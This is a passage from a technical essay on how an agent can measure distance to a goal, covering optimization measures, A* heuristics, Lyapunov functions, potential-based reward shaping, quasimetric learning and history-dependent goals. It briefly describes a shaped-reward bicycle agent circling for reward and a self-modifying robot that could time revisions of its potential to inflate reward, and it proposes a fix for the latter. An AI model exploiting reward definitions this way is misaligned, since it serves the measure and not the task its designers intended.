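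An agent must also fix its ordering of states before it looks at the results. In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair notes that if any ordering is allowed, any sequence of states seems to count as strong optimization towards its last state.

### Target sets and basins

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, drops the ranking as well. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved, so for the robot it would be the robot and the room together.

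One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps pull it back towards the right answer. Billiard balls in motion fail Flint's test, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle also fails, because its target set is no smaller than its basin and a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

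The target set is the same thing as a goal region, but the basin is a new idea, and it could be useful to an agent that modifies itself. Suppose the robot's old program gets it to the bay from anywhere on the near side of a wall, and its new program gets it there from either side. The new basin contains the old one, so the rewrite has lost no starting points. The robot can check this by comparing the two sets, if it can work out what they are. But a basin doesn't rank the states inside it, so knowing that both (4, 9) and (7, 9) lead to the bay doesn't tell the robot which is further along.

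Flint does not define a distance between states, but his account uses some notion of size or nearness in three places. The target set has to be small compared with the basin, which requires a measure, as in Yudkowsky's proposal. The square-root program only gets within the computer's precision of the true answer, so success means being near enough. Flint also grades robustness partly by the number of dimensions along which the system can absorb a disturbance, and partly by how large that disturbance can be.

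A critical review published with the essay observes that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system in its basin can't stop it from reaching the target. If so, robustness is how far the state is from the edge of the basin. Suppose the robot has enough charge left to travel 6 metres. At (4, 9) it is 4 metres from the bay, so someone could push it 2 metres further away and it would still reach the bay. Those 2 metres are a distance from a state to a set, this time the set of states outside the basin.

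Flint's account also shows a danger specific to self-modification. Adding a robot to a system of a ball in a valley makes the ball's arrival at the bottom more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over barriers. But it also makes the system fragile in new dimensions, those of the robot's code, which are the ones a self-modifying agent changes. Flipping one sign in that code might send the ball to the highest point instead.

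### Comparing policies instead of states

adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, moves the distance from states to behaviour. His question is whether a system is aiming at a goal, which he separates from whether it succeeds. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would lose consistently to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it would still be trying to win.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. To compute a policy's focus on a goal region G:

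1. Define a reward of 1 for states in G and 0 for all others.
2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning can produce with this reward, including half-trained ones. Call this set Pol_G.
3. Choose a distance between policies. For policies without randomness, the number of states in which they choose different actions will do.
4. Take the focus to be inversely proportional to the distance from the system's policy to Pol_G.

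The last step is like measuring the distance from a state to a goal region, but with policies instead of states. If the robot's map had 100 cells and its policy differed from the nearest trained policy in 5 of them, the distance would be 5. It would stay at 5 as the robot drove across the floor, because the policy wouldn't change. We can therefore use focus to check whether a rewrite has kept the robot aimed at the bay, but not to measure the robot's progress towards it.

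Michele Campolo raised an objection with a chain of N states. From each state, the agent can go back to the first state or on to the next. One agent learns from a reward at state k, the other from a reward at state k + 1. Both learn to go forward until they reach their reward and then return to the start to collect it again. Their policies differ only at state k, where the first agent turns back and the second goes on. With 1,000 states, they agree on 999. The share of states on which they differ approaches zero as N grows, even though their goal regions don't overlap.

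adamShimi accepted the example and suggested that perhaps behaviour cannot distinguish the two goals. That seems to concede too much, since anyone watching state k could tell the agents apart. The trouble comes from counting all states equally, including those the agents never visit. If k is 5, the first agent spends a fifth of its time at the state where they differ, however long the chain is. Weighting states by visits would help here, though the difference would still fade for a large k. It would also take no account of what is at stake, and state k + 1 might be over a cliff.

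The set Pol_G also causes a problem if training can start from any policy and stop immediately, because every policy then belongs to the set and has maximal focus on every goal. adamShimi wanted to require a minimum amount of training but found no satisfactory rule for setting it. Large goals are also too easy to aim at. Every policy has maximal focus on the region containing all states, so he proposed giving less weight to larger regions.

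Flint doubted that anyone could find a good distance between policies, since a tiny change to a program can transform what it does and a complete rewrite can leave its behaviour unchanged. adamShimi replied that he was comparing the policies' actions, not their code. The reply works, but a self-modifying agent then has to predict what a new program would do across many states before it can tell how far the program is from the old one.

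### When an agent needs more than an ordering

One argument for distance is that an agent with only an ordering of states can't tell how much remains to be done or which of two steps was larger, though whether this matters depends on the decision the agent has to make.

Distance matters when resources are limited. If the robot at (4, 9) has only enough charge to travel 3.5 metres, it will stop short of the bay, but it can't work this out just by ranking (5, 9) above (4, 9). Nor can it use the ranking to work out whether it will miss a deadline.

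The distance between states matters when the agent has to choose between risks. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair himself gives an example with five states, ranked from A (worst) to E (best). One action leads to B with 30 per cent probability and to D with 70 per cent. The other leads to A with 40 per cent probability and to E with 60 per cent. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected value of 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second action is better, and if E is worth 3.5, the first is better, even though the states are ranked in the same order in each case. Altair concludes that agents need a utility function for such choices, but that optimization in his broader sense does not require one.

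Converting the ordering into bits doesn't settle these choices properly. *Optimisation measures* (2023) gives a case with three outcomes, equally likely by default, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. A sure 3 is better than an even gamble between 0 and 4, which has an expected utility of 2. But the sure outcome scores 0.58 bits and the gamble averages 0.79, so an agent that maximized expected bits would gamble.

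Averages over time raise a similar problem. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that an agent with only an ordering can pick out the best, worst or median state it passed through, but can't average them. An agent that tests changes to its own program can rank the results if it runs both versions from the same starting state, but usually it can't return to that state. One version might then take the robot from (4, 9) to (5, 9) and another from (7, 9) to (7.5, 9). With only an ordering, the robot would know that both versions had helped, but not which had helped more.

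So the reply shows that an ordering alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a distance between states. In all these cases one number per state is enough, and a utility function can provide it without comparing pairs of states. Because of the battery and the deadline, that number has to measure metres or seconds of driving along a route the robot can actually take.

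## The case for measuring distance by the cost of reaching the goal

An agent can measure its distance from a goal by working out what it would have to do to reach it. The distance between two states is the least time, energy or effort the agent needs to get from one to the other, however close their coordinates are. One of the first AI programs linked the differences between a state and a goal to actions that could reduce them, but it didn't express those differences as a number.

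### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the current situation with the desired one, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operator (an action) that reduces it. If the operator can't be applied in the current situation, the program sets a subgoal of reaching a situation where it can.

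This handles the coffee robot better than counting differences does. If the robot is in Sam's office without coffee, the only difference from the goal is that Sam wants coffee, and the delivery operator removes it. Delivery requires the robot to have coffee, so the program looks for an operator that provides some. Picking up coffee requires being in the coffee shop, so the robot must first walk there. This chain of subgoals gives the robot its next action, which the count of differences does not.

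Programmers had to specify which operators removed which differences in GPS. Newell (1963) explains in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that the core of the program represented objects, operators and differences only in the abstract. For each kind of problem, a programmer had to write routines for finding differences, an order in which to tackle them, and a "table of connections" between differences and operators. This version of GPS had two such packages, one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle.

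A self-modifying agent would have to write part of this table itself. If the floor robot adds battery charge to its state, it also has to discover that driving to the charger fixes a low charge. Even a complete table doesn't measure how much work is left, because the differences have no common unit.

### Cost-to-go and the wall

Cost-to-go provides the unit. For a single goal state g, it is

d\*(s, g) = the minimum, over all plans that lead from s to g, of the summed cost of the plan's actions

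The agent measures its distance to a goal region as the smallest cost of reaching any state in the region. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) define the cost of reaching a set of goals this way in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. The definition has the same form as the distance from a point to a region, but uses the cost of getting there in place of a metric.

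If a wall crosses the robot's floor at x = 5, from y = 1 to y = 10, the only way past it is the 1-metre gap at the bottom. The robot is a point here, and each metre of driving costs 1. The shortest route from (4, 9) goes to the end of the wall at (5, 1) (√65, or about 8.1 metres) and then to the nearest corner of the loading bay at (8, 8) (√58, or about 7.6 metres). The total is about 15.7 metres, although the bay is only 4 metres away in a straight line.

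| Position | Straight-line distance to the bay | Shortest drive to the bay |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 9), the start | 4.0 m | 15.7 m |
| (4.9, 9), next to the wall | 3.1 m | 15.6 m |
| (4.5, 5), halfway to the gap | 4.6 m | 11.6 m |
| (5, 1), the end of the wall | 7.6 m | 7.6 m |

Driving straight at the wall reduces the robot's straight-line distance to the goal by 0.9 metres but shortens the remaining drive by only 6 centimetres. If the robot takes the correct route, the straight-line distance nearly doubles by the time it reaches the gap. A robot that measured progress by straight-line distance would therefore prefer to drive at the wall.

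Cost-to-go satisfies the triangle inequality. The best plan from a to b, followed by the best plan from b to c, is itself a plan from a to c, so the best plan from a to c can't have a higher cost. But cost-to-go need not be symmetric. A robot can knock a vase off a table in one action, and there may be no sequence of actions that puts it back together. *Progress-JEPA* (2026), a paper on learned world models, follows the usual convention of assigning an infinite distance when the agent can't get from the first state to the second.

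Cost-to-go is therefore a quasimetric. In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang and colleagues prove the converse, that every quasimetric on a set of states is the cost-to-go of some possible environment. They contrast this with the case of a single fixed goal, where cost-to-go can be any function of the state. The quasimetric structure appears only when the agent compares costs across many goals.

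This theorem supports the argument that goals require a distance, but less strongly than it might seem to. If an agent knows the least cost of reaching every possible goal, those costs form a quasimetric, whether or not its designer thought of them as one. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent has to store those costs.

The theorem also concerns the best possible behaviour, which may differ from what the agent would actually do. Suppose the robot's current program takes 5 seconds to get from a to b and 5 seconds from b to c, but wanders for 30 seconds when told to go from a to c. These times break the triangle inequality, so if a self-modifying agent measures distance by how long its present program takes, the result may not be a quasimetric.

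### How wrong an estimate can be

Agents rarely know the exact cost-to-go, so they use estimates. Hart and colleagues, who devised A\*, worked out which errors are harmless. In their notation, A\* ranks each state n that it has found by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly explores from the state with the lowest f, and stops when that state is in the goal region. Because f includes g, A\* avoids greedy search's mistake of ignoring the cost of each move.

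An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true cost-to-go. With an admissible h, the first route A\* returns is always a lowest-cost one. Suppose the lowest-cost route costs C. Until the search finishes, there is always an unexplored state on that route whose g is correct. Since h at that state is no more than the true remaining cost, its f is at most C. A goal state reached by a higher-cost route has an f above C, so the algorithm explores the lowest-cost route first. Hart and colleagues also assume that every action costs at least some fixed positive amount, which stops the search from following an endless series of steps with ever smaller costs.

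The straight-line distance is off by almost 12 metres at (4, 9), but A\* will still find the best route because the estimate is admissible. It will waste effort, though, exploring many positions near the wall before it tries the gap. An estimate of zero everywhere is also admissible, but it doesn't guide the search at all.

Overestimates are riskier because they can make A\* return a worse route. Suppose there is also a ramp over the wall, and the route using it costs 17. If h is 10 at the end of the wall, where the true value is 7.6, then f there is 8.1 + 10 = 18.1. A\* can then return the ramp route, although the route through the gap costs only 15.7. But by the same argument as before, if h never exceeds the true cost by more than some amount, the route A\* returns can't cost more than the best one by more than that amount.

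A stronger condition than admissibility is consistency, which requires that for any two states m and n

h(m) ≤ d\*(m, n) + h(n)

This is a form of the triangle inequality. Hart and colleagues give an example in which h is 8 at the start and 1 at a state 6 units away. If every route from the start to the goal is at least 8 units long, then at least 2 units must remain at the second state, so the agent already has enough information to raise the estimate there from 1 to 2. With a consistent estimate, A\* never has to explore a state twice. Ties aside, it also explores no state that another algorithm could safely skip using the same information.

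If a metric or quasimetric never overstates the cost of a single action, then the distance h from a state to the goal region is a consistent estimate of the cost of reaching the goal, because the triangle inequality extends the bound from single actions to whole routes. Since h is also zero inside the region, it is admissible. An agent that invents its own distance function can use this condition as a test, since it only has to check single actions.

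### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers often use a less demanding progress measure called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It gives each state a number V that is zero in the goal region and positive outside it, and V always falls as the system moves under its controller. If V falls by at least a fixed amount at every step, the system must reach the goal, and dividing the starting value by that amount gives the maximum number of steps. Without such a minimum, the system may not arrive in finite time, since V could drop by 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and never reach zero.

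Straight-line distance is not a Lyapunov function for a robot that drives round the wall, because it rises from 4 to 7.6 metres on the way to the gap. Cost-to-go is one for a robot that takes the shortest route. The continuous-time version of this fact is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, write as

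min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + ∇d\*(s, g) · f(s, a) ] = 0

Here c is the cost per unit of time, f is the velocity that the action produces, and ∇d\* is the slope of the cost-to-go. The equation means that under the best action, the cost-to-go falls exactly as fast as the agent incurs cost. If cost is measured in seconds, each second the robot drives along the best route takes one second off the remaining time.

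Many other functions also pass the Lyapunov test. Twice the cost-to-go, or its square, still falls all the way to the goal. So does the time the robot's current program will take to get there, provided that the program always arrives. This makes a Lyapunov function easier to find than the exact cost-to-go, but passing the test doesn't show that the program is efficient. If a program takes 30 seconds to make a 10-second trip, its remaining time still falls by one second every second. Since a Lyapunov function is specific to a particular controller, an agent that rewrites its controller has to check the function again.

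### Adding a distance to the reward

A reinforcement learning agent whose only reward comes at the goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Rewarding it for getting closer can help, but it can also backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm on learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

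Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give each state s a potential Φ(s), and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the agent gains by approaching and loses by retreating. The best policy stays the same because the extra payments cancel. Over a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ they add up to

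[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in the middle of the path cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end, which the designer can arrange by making it zero at the goal, the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the agent starts, so it shifts every policy's score by the same amount. On a path that never ends, the last term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

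With the wall in place, γ = 1, a reward of −1 per metre, and Φ equal to minus the straight-line distance, any route from (4, 9) to the bay earns 4 extra. The 15.7-metre route scores −11.7 instead of −15.7 and a 20-metre route scores −16 instead of −20, so the shorter route still scores higher. Driving up to the wall earns an extra 0.9 and driving back loses it, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth.

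Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that the extra rewards must sum to zero around any cycle, and state that a general form of this condition is both necessary and sufficient. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare potential shaping to a gradient in physics. A hiker who returns to her starting point has gained no net height, whatever her route. They also stress that the guarantee holds whatever effects the agent's actions have, which is useful for an agent whose abilities may change.

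The guarantee covers what the agent should finally learn, but not how fast it learns. A bad potential can slow learning down, according to an online textbook from the University of Queensland. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these rewards has the same effect on what an agent learns as using the potential to set its initial estimates of how good its actions are. A distance used this way is a first guess that experience can correct. A robot that starts with straight-line distance will probably spend some time at the wall, but it can learn to drive round it.

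The best potential is minus the cost-to-go. Each metre of the best route then brings a cost of 1 and a reward of 1, which cancel out, while a wrong move gives the robot an immediate net loss. Klassen notes that this potential would make learning easy, and that a good potential should therefore approximate it. In one of his examples, a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the potential is minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, because each attempt makes about 0.8 squares of progress. In another, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential is the number of these stages it has completed.

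An agent that revises its potential during a task has to be careful about how it calculates its reward. Suppose the robot starts with straight-line distance, discovers the wall while still at (4, 9), and switches to the length of the drive. Its potential there changes from −4 to −15.7. If it uses the new function from then on, it will receive a total reward of 15.7 on the way to the bay instead of 4. A robot that could choose when to revise would then have a reason to do so where the revision added the most reward. To prevent this, on the step where it switches, the robot can subtract the old potential of the state it leaves from the new potential of the state it enters. The rewards then cancel as before.

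### Learning the distance from experience

Quasimetric reinforcement learning tries to learn the cost-to-go between all pairs of states from records of what the agent has done. Wang and colleagues train a neural network d to solve this problem:

- Make the average distance d(s, g) between pairs of states as large as possible.
- For every recorded step from s to s′, keep d(s, s′) no larger than the cost of that step.

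They compare this to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains. The objects stop moving when the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them is the length of that chain. In the learned space, the recorded steps are the links. The triangle inequality keeps the distance between two states at or below the cost of every recorded path between them, and the maximization raises it to the lowest of those costs.

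The points (4.9, 9) and (5.1, 9) are 20 centimetres apart on opposite sides of the wall. No recorded step crosses the wall, so the only chain of steps between them goes through the gap. Training raises the learned distance between them to 16 metres. In Hart and colleagues' terms, keeping the distance across each step below the step's cost makes it a consistent estimate, and training searches for the largest such estimate.

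The network's architecture ensures that it obeys the triangle inequality throughout training, as it must. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common designs. A Metric Residual Network adds a symmetric distance to an asymmetric remainder. An Interval Quasimetric Embedding turns each state into sets of numbers, forms intervals from the numbers of the two states, and measures the total length the intervals cover. Putting such a network into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm works less well. Wang and colleagues explain that these algorithms pass through estimates for imperfect policies on the way to the best one, and those estimates need not be quasimetrics.

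Wang and colleagues prove that their method recovers the exact cost-to-go if the network can represent any quasimetric and the data cover enough states and steps. The second condition is hard to meet. If the robot has never driven through a shortcut, the learned distance will be too large because no chain includes that shortcut. The method also assumes that actions have predictable results, so it counts a step that worked once by luck as a link in the chain, even if that step would fail the next 99 times.

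More recent methods differ mainly in what they use to hold the distances down:

- **Recorded journeys.** If a robot once took 40 seconds to get from one state to another, the least time is at most 40 seconds. *Progress-JEPA* uses the lengths of recorded journeys as training labels for this reason. They are cheap, but a journey with a long detour gives a loose bound.
- **Several steps at once.** *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws attention to the gap between the distance that recorded behaviour covers and the least distance possible, since some earlier methods recover only the first. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) describes the multistep approach, which adds up the costs of a random number of recorded steps and then uses the network's own estimate for the rest of the way. It improves performance on distant goals, but depends on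 stronger assumptions and can suffer when the assumed quasimetric structure is wrong.
- **The slope of the distance.** Giammarino and Qureshi replace recorded steps with a rule for how steeply the distance may change. If the agent can move at speed 1 in every direction, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation reduces to the condition that the slope has length 1 everywhere outside the goal. Training then needs only samples of states and goals, which a map can supply.

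*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* tries to fix two weaknesses in the slope condition with a method called ReQRL. Many agents can't move equally well in all directions. A car can't drive sideways, but it can end up slightly to one side by turning, going forward, turning back and reversing. In a simplified model with a top speed of 1 metre per second, these four manoeuvres, at 0.2 seconds each, move the car about 4 centimetres sideways. A rule that considers only the directions available at one instant misses this sideways movement. ReQRL estimates which states the agent can reach within a short period, and requires the best such move to reduce the distance by the length of that period.

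The other weakness is that the condition doesn't distinguish the straight-line distance from the length of the drive round the wall, because both have a slope of length 1 almost everywhere on the robot's floor. ReQRL adds the rule that at the edge of an obstacle, the distance may not decrease towards the obstacle. Just to the left of the wall at (5, 9), the straight-line distance breaks this rule because it decreases towards the wall, while the length of the drive satisfies it because it decreases along the wall, towards the gap.

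ReQRL separately estimates what the agent's controls can do and what the world blocks. This could suit a self-modifying agent, since a new motor program would require a new estimate only of what the controls can do.

All these methods learn distances between single states. To measure the distance to the loading bay, the robot still has to search the bay for the point with the smallest distance. That is easy for a small square, but could be slow for a goal region that fixes one variable out of hundreds and leaves the rest free.

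### The circularity objection

An agent that knows the exact cost-to-go, and so could use it as its distance, has already solved its problem. At each state it can pick the action that minimizes the cost of the action plus the cost-to-go from the next state, and this takes it to the goal by the lowest-cost route. The exact distance, like a perfect ranking, is therefore as hard to work out as the plan itself. Hart and colleagues noted in 1968 that the true cost of the best path through a state may be what the searcher wants to find.

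The objection rules out exact cost-to-go as a shortcut, but not an approximation that is easy to compute. How accurate it must be depends on what else the agent does. An agent that searches ahead can use straight-line distance despite the wall, because the search will find the gap, but an agent that just moves to whichever state looks nearest to the goal can't rely on that measure.

The approximation also has to be worth its computing time. Hart and colleagues consider a road map on which the goal city is x units east and y units north. The straight-line distance √(x² + y²) is a good estimate, but (x + y)/2 takes less arithmetic and is still admissible, so it may save time overall even if the search explores a few more cities. The sum x + y can overestimate the road distance, but it usually still leads to the best route because roads are usually much longer than straight lines.

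Learning the distance partly answers the objection, since the agent can reuse it for later goals. The approach therefore suits agents that get many goals in a stable world better than agents that change themselves often, because each change can make part of what the agent learned out of date.

### When the agent's abilities change

Cost-to-go depends on the agent as well as the world. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, measures the cost of a goal by the energy, time and other resources an agent spends getting from a starting state to an end state. When he compares agents, he assumes they have physically identical bodies. Without this assumption, the distance between the same two states could differ from agent to agent.

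A self-modifying agent can be in that position relative to its past self. Suppose the robot has driven 2 metres of its route, so that 13.7 metres remain. It then writes a motor program that lets it climb straight over the wall at no extra cost. The distance to the bay drops to 3.9 metres, although the robot, the wall and the bay did not move during the rewrite. The robot's distance has fallen by 11.8 metres since the start, 2 from driving and 9.8 from the rewrite.

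Some improvements don't change the cost-to-go. If the robot's old program took a 20-metre route and a new one finds the 15.7-metre route using the same moves, only the cost under the robot's own program has fallen, because the cost-to-go was always the cost of the best route. An agent has to track the cost under its own program to count better planning as progress, but it needs the cost-to-go to know what is possible for it.

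The robot can separate progress in the world from changes in itself by measuring the distance from the same position twice, once with its old abilities and once with its new ones. To do this, it must keep a model of its old abilities. The new measurement also assumes that the climbing program works as predicted. If the robot has only overestimated its climbing ability, the calculated distance will drop by the same amount, and the error won't show until the robot reaches the wall.

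## The case against starting from states

Straight-line distance, rankings of states and the cost of the drive all assume that the states have already been defined and that some of them count as success. There are two reasons to doubt this. Many goals concern what happens along the way, which a single state may not record. An agent may also have to know its goal before it can decide which situations to treat as different states.

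### Goals about histories

Spacecraft engineers often need goals that cover a stretch of time. In 2006, Michel Ingham and colleagues published a definition of a goal as a constraint on a variable's history over a time interval. Steunebrink and colleagues compare this older definition with their own.

*Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System* (Barrett, Knight and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. An operator orders a spacecraft to transmit data for ten minutes, but the transmitter works only when warm. The planning software therefore adds a goal of bringing its temperature to between 10 and 20 °C and another of keeping it there throughout the transmission. A reading of 15 °C at the end doesn't show whether the second goal succeeded, because the temperature could have dropped below 10 °C halfway through.

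The definition is also used outside spacecraft engineering. *An Ontology for State Analysis* (Wagner, Rouquette and colleagues, 2012) uses it in a method that engineers adopted for the controls of the European Extremely Large Telescope, which has to coordinate over a thousand mirror segments.

Goals such as "visit A and then B" and "never enter C" raise the same difficulty. If the floor robot is at (9, 9), its coordinates don't show where it has been. Swan and colleagues' triples attach a time interval to each goal, but they still test one moment at a time.

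Rewards have a similar limit. A reward function is Markov if each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no Markov reward function that expresses them. By their main standard, a reward function expresses a task if all the acceptable policies earn the same total reward and every other policy earns less.

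Suppose the robot passes two junctions and reaches the second whichever way it turns at the first. Its task is to turn left once and right once, in either order. If left-right and right-left each earn 10, then left-left and right-right must total 20, because the two pairs of routes contain the same four turns. If left-left earns 8, right-right earns 12, which is more than either acceptable route. At best, the designer can make all four routes earn 10. Abel and colleagues use a task with this structure, and another in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever it is.

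To see how common such tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the problem grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. Random sets of policies probably look little like the tasks people want done, so we can't infer from this experiment how often a designer would run into the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions rather than counterexamples, for tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

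Rewarding an agent for ending in a goal region is one kind of Markov reward, so a goal region over the same states can't express these tasks either.

### Adding one bit of memory

A designer can answer this objection by putting the missing history into the state. Suppose the robot has to pick up a parcel and then deliver it to the loading bay, on the floor without the wall. The pick-up area is

P = all (x, y) with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 8 ≤ y ≤ 10.

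The state becomes (x, y, m), where m is a memory bit. It starts at 0, changes to 1 when the robot enters P, and then stays at 1. The goal region is

G′ = all (x, y, 1) with 8 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 8 ≤ y ≤ 10.

The robot fails the goal test at (9, 9, 0) and passes it at (9, 9, 1). The goal about history is now an ordinary region, so the test again needs only the current state. Adding memory also works at the junctions. If the robot stores its first turn, the second junction becomes two states, and the designer can reward a right turn in one and a left turn in the other.

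The extra bit repairs the goal test but not the distance:

| State | Straight-line distance to the bay | Shortest drive to finish the task |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 9, 0), the start | 4 m | 8 m |
| (5, 9, 0), one metre towards the bay | 3 m | 9 m |
| (8, 9, 0), at the bay with no parcel | 0 m | 12 m |
| (2, 9, 1), parcel collected | 6 m | 6 m |

Treating m as a third coordinate, with 0 and 1 one unit apart, hardly helps. The robot at (8, 9, 0) would then be at distance 1 from the goal region, even though it still had 12 metres to drive. Cost-to-go gives the right answer because it accounts for how the robot can change m.

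*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) generalises the memory bit to a reward machine, a small set of memory states U with rules for moving between them when certain events happen. In the paper's office example, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves from its first memory state to its second when the agent gets the coffee, and it ends the task without a reward if the agent steps on a decoration. The reward may depend on history when we consider only the environment's states S, but it is Markov over the pairs in S × U.

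*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this office with 12 × 9 = 108 positions. Position determines the reward for a coffee delivery only when combined with the memory state. The coffee robot described earlier doesn't have this problem because one of the five dimensions of its state space is whether it is carrying coffee.

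The results of Abel and colleagues therefore apply to a fixed state space, and a designer who can add states can often avoid them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues later resolved one of their own counterexamples by constructing new states. It rejects another, which requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. This seems reasonable, since the two policies produce identical behaviour.

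### The cost of longer histories

"Never enter C" requires one bit, which switches on if the robot enters C and never switches off. Keeping a temperature steady requires a timer. The transmitter's timer would count the seconds spent between 10 and 20 °C and return to zero whenever the temperature left that range. The goal region is then every state in which the timer has reached 600. A timer that counts whole seconds from 0 to 600 has 601 values, so it multiplies the size of the state space by 601.

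The memory a robot needs to track the places it has visited depends on whether their order matters. If the robot must visit ten places in a fixed order, it needs only a counter with 11 values, from 0 to 10. If it may visit them in any order, it has to remember which ones it has visited, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. Storing the entire history would cover every case, but a robot with four possible moves has 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, sequences of 30 moves. The robot would also never be in the same state twice, so it couldn't easily apply what it learned in one state to another.

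*Goals and the Structure of Experience* argues against starting from states because some goals require an exponentially large state space. A rat that must visit several locations in sequence, each within a certain time of the last, would generally need a variable for every location and a timer for every interval. For ten locations and nine 60-second timers, that is 2¹⁰ × 61⁹, or about 10¹⁹ combinations. But if a missed deadline sends the rat back to the beginning, one counter and one timer are enough, which makes 11 × 61 = 671 combinations. The state space does grow exponentially when the rat can visit the locations in any order, or when it has many unrelated goals at once, but not for every long sequence.

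A reward machine has finitely many memory states, so it can't keep an unlimited count of visits to a place. A state space with an unbounded counter could contain a goal region that depends on that count, but the agent would have infinitely many values to learn about.

Sensor errors can also corrupt the memory. If the robot wrongly detects a pick-up, m changes to 1, and the robot drives to the bay empty and counts this as a success. A later position reading would correct an error in x or y, but not in m. To handle this, Parac and colleagues have the agent keep a probability for each memory state. In their experiments with noisy event detection, the agent learned its own reward machines and performed about as well as agents with handwritten ones.

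An agent that gets new goals may also lack a record of the relevant history. If someone asks a robot at noon to deliver whatever it picked up that morning, and the robot kept no record, it can't work out the value of the new bit.

### Regions and utility functions

A goal region G is equivalent to a utility function with two values, 1 inside G and 0 outside. When the agent is unsure where a plan will lead, the expected utility is

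1 × P(the agent ends in G) + 0 × P(it does not) = P(the agent ends in G).

A region therefore ranks plans only by their probability of success. Suppose one plan gets the robot into the bay 90 per cent of the time and otherwise sends it down a stairwell. Another succeeds 89 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot a metre short. The first plan ranks higher. But if reaching the bay is worth 1, stopping a metre short 0.5 and falling down the stairs −10, the first plan has an expected utility of −0.1 and the second about 0.95, so the second is much better.

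Abel and colleagues make the same complaint about a standard teaching example, a small grid with one goal square and one square on fire. The task of reaching the goal as fast as possible doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stays at the start forever.

A designer can get around this by using several regions and assigning a number to each. Being within a metre of the bay could be worth 0.5, being in the bay another 0.5, and being in the stairwell −10. Sums of this kind can reproduce any utility function with finitely many values, and the rewards in Swan and colleagues' triples serve the same purpose. But the trade-offs then depend on the numbers rather than the regions.

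Finding those numbers can be hard. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier paper on the difficulty of putting a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Regions don't need such figures and are easy to combine. In the software that Barrett and colleagues describe, a goal of staying between 0 and 50 °C merges with one of staying between 10 and 20 °C, since a temperature in the narrower range satisfies both. A range of 0 to 5 °C doesn't overlap with 10 to 20 °C, so the planner detects the conflict and tries another plan. Two utility functions can always be added, but the sum depends on their relative scale and doesn't show whether the goals conflict.

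Regions can also handle some kinds of uncertainty directly. Wagner and colleagues describe "knowledge goals", which limit how uncertain the system's estimate of a variable may be. The robot's goal could be that its estimated position is in the bay and that the estimate is accurate to 0.1 metres. This goal is a region in a space of beliefs about the floor instead of positions on it. It still doesn't specify how bad each kind of failure would be.

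### States built from goals

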